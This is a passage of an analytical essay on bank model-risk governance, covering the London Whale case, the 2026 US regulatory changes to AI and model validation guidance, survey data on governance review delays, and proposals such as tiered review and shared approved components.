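The best-known failure came less than a year after the guidance, in early 2012, when a JPMorgan Chase trading unit in London adopted a new version of the model that measured how much it could lose. The new version showed much less risk, and the unit went on to lose about $6 billion in the London Whale affair. *Model Risk Governance*, a set of lecture slides by Osterrieder, summarises the case as traders modifying a model to reduce the reported risk. The bank's model-review group had approved the change. A review group can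 therefore examine the right model and still give in to the people it is supposed to restrain.

### What changed in 2026

US regulators have since replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The OCC had already begun to loosen it for small banks by telling them they didn't need to validate every model each year, according to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued its replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

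Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a footnote. It still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model for credit scores. Banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to generative tools, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out, but those duties don't come with the detailed steps that made SR 11-7 useful.

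The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and OCC staff prepared it with the help of AI. The three documents treat a release quite differently:

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework |
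|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Quantitative models | Complex quantitative models, including non-generative AI | Generative and agentic AI |
| Validators | No part in building or using the model, and no stake in the result | "Sufficient independence" to be objective | Independence can vary with the use |
| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, or under a temporary exception | Also for "an urgent business need", with suitable controls | A bank "may" assess each use before deployment |
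| Power to stop | Control staff should have authority to restrict use | Reviewers should have the standing to effect change | Governance "may" include approval at set stages |
| If a bank falls short | A failure to meet supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for that alone | No enforceable standards |

The new exception for urgent business need is the most worrying of these changes, because any team that is late for a launch can claim an urgent need. In 2011 the regulators' example of a reason to use a model before validating it was a shortage of data, which has nothing to do with a launch date. In the April guidance, they ask banks to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to consider limits or closer monitoring, but they no longer mention a timetable for finishing the validation.

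In other respects, the two versions are closer than the table suggests. Both judge independence more by results than by reporting lines, and the 2026 guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge. Asking less of a small bank with three simple models is also sensible. The agencies attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling.

Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. But in August the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a joint rule on such practices and on formal criticism of banks. The OCC presented the rule as a way to focus on the most significant risks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that raise the bar for criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner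 Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI.

The federal standard has therefore not survived pressure in its original form, but banks' own gates may still work. A bank that has employed validators for 15 years may keep them because they save it money, and nobody seems to have measured whether banks have cut their validation teams since April. Since the change, though, a validator under pressure can warn the head of lending with much less confidence that examiners would object to an early release.

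Supervision of generative AI in banks is still taking shape. In April the OCC announced that the three agencies planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that by June regulators were questioning banks about it but weren't yet prescriptive. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, may ask for more. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can use.

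### Is central review too slow?

Even an effective review process can do harm if it delays every release. Critics of central review argue that a slow committee delays useful tools and leads teams to avoid it, so that the riskiest projects get no review. The claim about delay is plausible, because backlogs build up when releases arrive faster than reviewers can check them.

Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* (2026) draws on a survey by the research firm NewtonX. It covered 100 leaders, from directors to chief technology and data officers, and 100 practitioners, such as team leads and senior engineers, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the US, Canada or Europe. Zapier sells automation software and recommends building controls into it, so it has an interest in finding that manual review is too slow.

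In the survey, 99% of leaders said governance or risk reviews had delayed AI projects, and 49% said this happened frequently or almost always. Two-thirds of practitioners reported nine or more hours of extra work a month as a result, and 16% reported 33 hours or more. When asked about the main source of friction, 36% named waiting for reviews and approvals, the most common answer.

The evidence for bypassing is thinner. Asked what they do when governance slows a project, practitioners answered:

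| Response | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Put exceptions or temporary controls in place | 45% |
| Reduce the project's scope | 31% |
| Pause until it meets the requirements | 19% |
| Carry on with the risk unresolved | 5% |

An exception can be part of a well-run gate. Under the 2011 bank guidance, a temporary exception with a deadline and limits on use was the proper way to handle a model that couldn't wait. If the exception were agreed informally and never written down, it would be a bypass. Zapier concluded from the 45% that governance had become an obstacle teams "route around", but it didn't ask which kind of exception its respondents meant. Half of practitioners did say that gaps in governance usually get resolved through ad hoc discussions or meetings, which suggests that many of the exceptions have little written record.

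Reducing the scope may even mean the review is working as intended. If the broadband company's reviewers object to the refund tool and the team launches without it, customers still get answers to their questions, with no refund tool for fraudsters to exploit.

Only 5% admitted to carrying on regardless. People tend to under-report this, so the true share is probably higher. Leaders were also more optimistic than practitioners. Leaders' most common answer was that teams wait for approval (44%), and only 27% mentioned exceptions or workarounds. If the samples were random, chance alone would not normally produce an 18-point gap between two groups of 100. An executive who wants to know whether teams actually wait for approval should ask the engineers.

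The survey also contains some evidence that review gates do stop some projects. Among leaders, 93% said governance constraints had at least occasionally kept AI projects from reaching production, and 81% of practitioners said reducing risk takes priority when it conflicts with delivery. Both answers are based on recollection rather than records, and projects said to have failed because of governance may have had other problems too. Still, the answers suggest that governance is not a formality everyone ignores.

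### Shortening the queue without removing the gate

Few of the practitioners wanted to abolish review. The largest group, 39%, favoured oversight that adapts to the level of risk, and another 32% favoured letting teams make their own decisions within shared limits. Only 13% wanted a central team to decide everything, and 16% wanted hardly any oversight.

In tiered review, reviewers spend less time on small risks so they can spend more on large ones. Suppose the broadband company has 20 AI releases a month and gives each a three-day review, which takes 60 days of reviewers' time. If 14 of the releases are minor, the company could spend half a day on each of those and five days on each of the other six. The total would fall to 37 days, even though the risky releases would get more attention.

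The tiers have to be based on the possible damage, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors from the framework, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are and what permissions the system has.

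Tiering puts pressure on the classification, because a team can get a half-day review just by describing its release as minor. A reviewer can guard against this by picking two of the 14 minor releases at random each month and rechecking them in full. If one in ten minor releases belongs in the higher tier, 24 rechecks over a year have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Most misclassified releases will still go undetected, but finding one is enough to show the company that teams are misclassifying releases.

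A company can also approve common components once and let teams reuse them. Suppose a thorough test of a refund service, with its caps and logs, takes eight days. If five teams each build their own, reviewers need 40 days, but if all five share one approved service and reviewers spend two days checking how each assistant uses it, they need only 18. The approval should name the version and the conditions of use, because a service that is safe when trained staff operate it may not be safe when customers can talk to it directly. Reviewers still need the two days for each assistant because approved parts can fail in combination, as OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o seem to have done.

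Deadlines for reviewers are popular and easy to set, but their effect depends entirely on what happens when a reviewer misses one. If the release then goes ahead automatically, an overloaded team approves releases simply by not responding, so review disappears whenever the company is busiest. The releases that get through this way will probably be the complicated ones. If the case instead goes to a senior manager, who must find another reviewer or sign a waiver, the deadline speeds up review and someone still has to sign off on the release. The manager also learns that the team is short of reviewers.

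### Do companies with governance tools ship more?

Vendors answer the bottleneck objection with a more appealing claim, that good governance makes companies faster. Zapier predicts that organisations with the right controls will "move faster because governance will compound their speed". In its survey, 96% of leaders agreed that building governance into tools and workflows helps teams move faster with confidence. Yet only 9% said such built-in enforcement was what had most helped them scale AI safely so far, the lowest share for any option. Zapier explains that few companies have built it yet. This is plausible, but it would also mean that most of the 96% were predicting a benefit they had not yet experienced.

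A more persuasive sales claim would be that companies with governance tools get more AI projects into production. That can easily be true even if the tools have no effect. In another invented example, ten large companies have 40 AI projects each and buy governance software, while 90 small companies have four projects each and don't. A quarter of all projects reach production, with or without the software, so the buyers average ten live projects and the others average one. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its customers ship ten times as many projects.

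This is a selection effect, because the companies that chose the software already differed from those that didn't. Comparing the share of projects released, instead of the number, would remove the difference in this example but not others. For instance, companies with good data and experienced engineers may be better at both shipping and governance. A company may also buy the software only after it has enough live systems to need it. Either explanation could account for Sinch's finding that financial firms with more mature safeguards were further along in deployment.

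Zapier's survey has its own selection problem, because it excluded organisations that had only experimental pilots. A company whose committee had blocked every project couldn't have taken part. The survey may therefore understate how badly review can hold up projects, which would bias it against Zapier's own argument.

A fair test would follow similar companies over time and give some of them, preferably chosen at random, the governance software a year before the rest. It would measure the share of proposed projects that each company released and how long they took. It would also have to count the projects that reviewers sent back and the incidents after release, because a tool that approved every project would also increase launches.
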